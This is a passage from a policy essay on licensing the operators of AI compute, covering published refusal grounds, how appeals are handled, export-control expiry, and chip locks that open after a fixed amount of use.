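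If governments build an authoriser, they should publish its grounds for refusing a licence, including the thresholds. Private letters like those in the November rule would be a bad model, because a company could lose its machines for breaking a rule it had never seen.

An appeals process needs a rule for what happens while an appeal is pending. The Entity List's current rules favour the government, because a committee of officials from several departments can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. If operating licences worked the same way, mistakes would take longer to correct than to make.

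An authoriser could instead keep renewing licences until an appeal was over, but a barred operator would then appeal just to gain time. In 30 days, 758 H100s running at full speed could perform about 1.9 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Ten thousand could perform more than twice the threshold. A sensible compromise would let small operators keep running during an appeal, but stop large ones at once and compensate them if the authoriser turned out to be wrong.

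Expiry dates are a weaker safeguard than they look, because governments can extend controls past them. The main US export control statute expired in 2001, and presidents kept the controls going under emergency powers until Congress passed a new statute in 2018. An expiry date works better if nobody can extend it. A designer could build each chip so that its lock opens permanently after a fixed number of operations, equal to perhaps six years of heavy use. Smugglers could also wait for the lock to open, but their chips would be about six years old by then.
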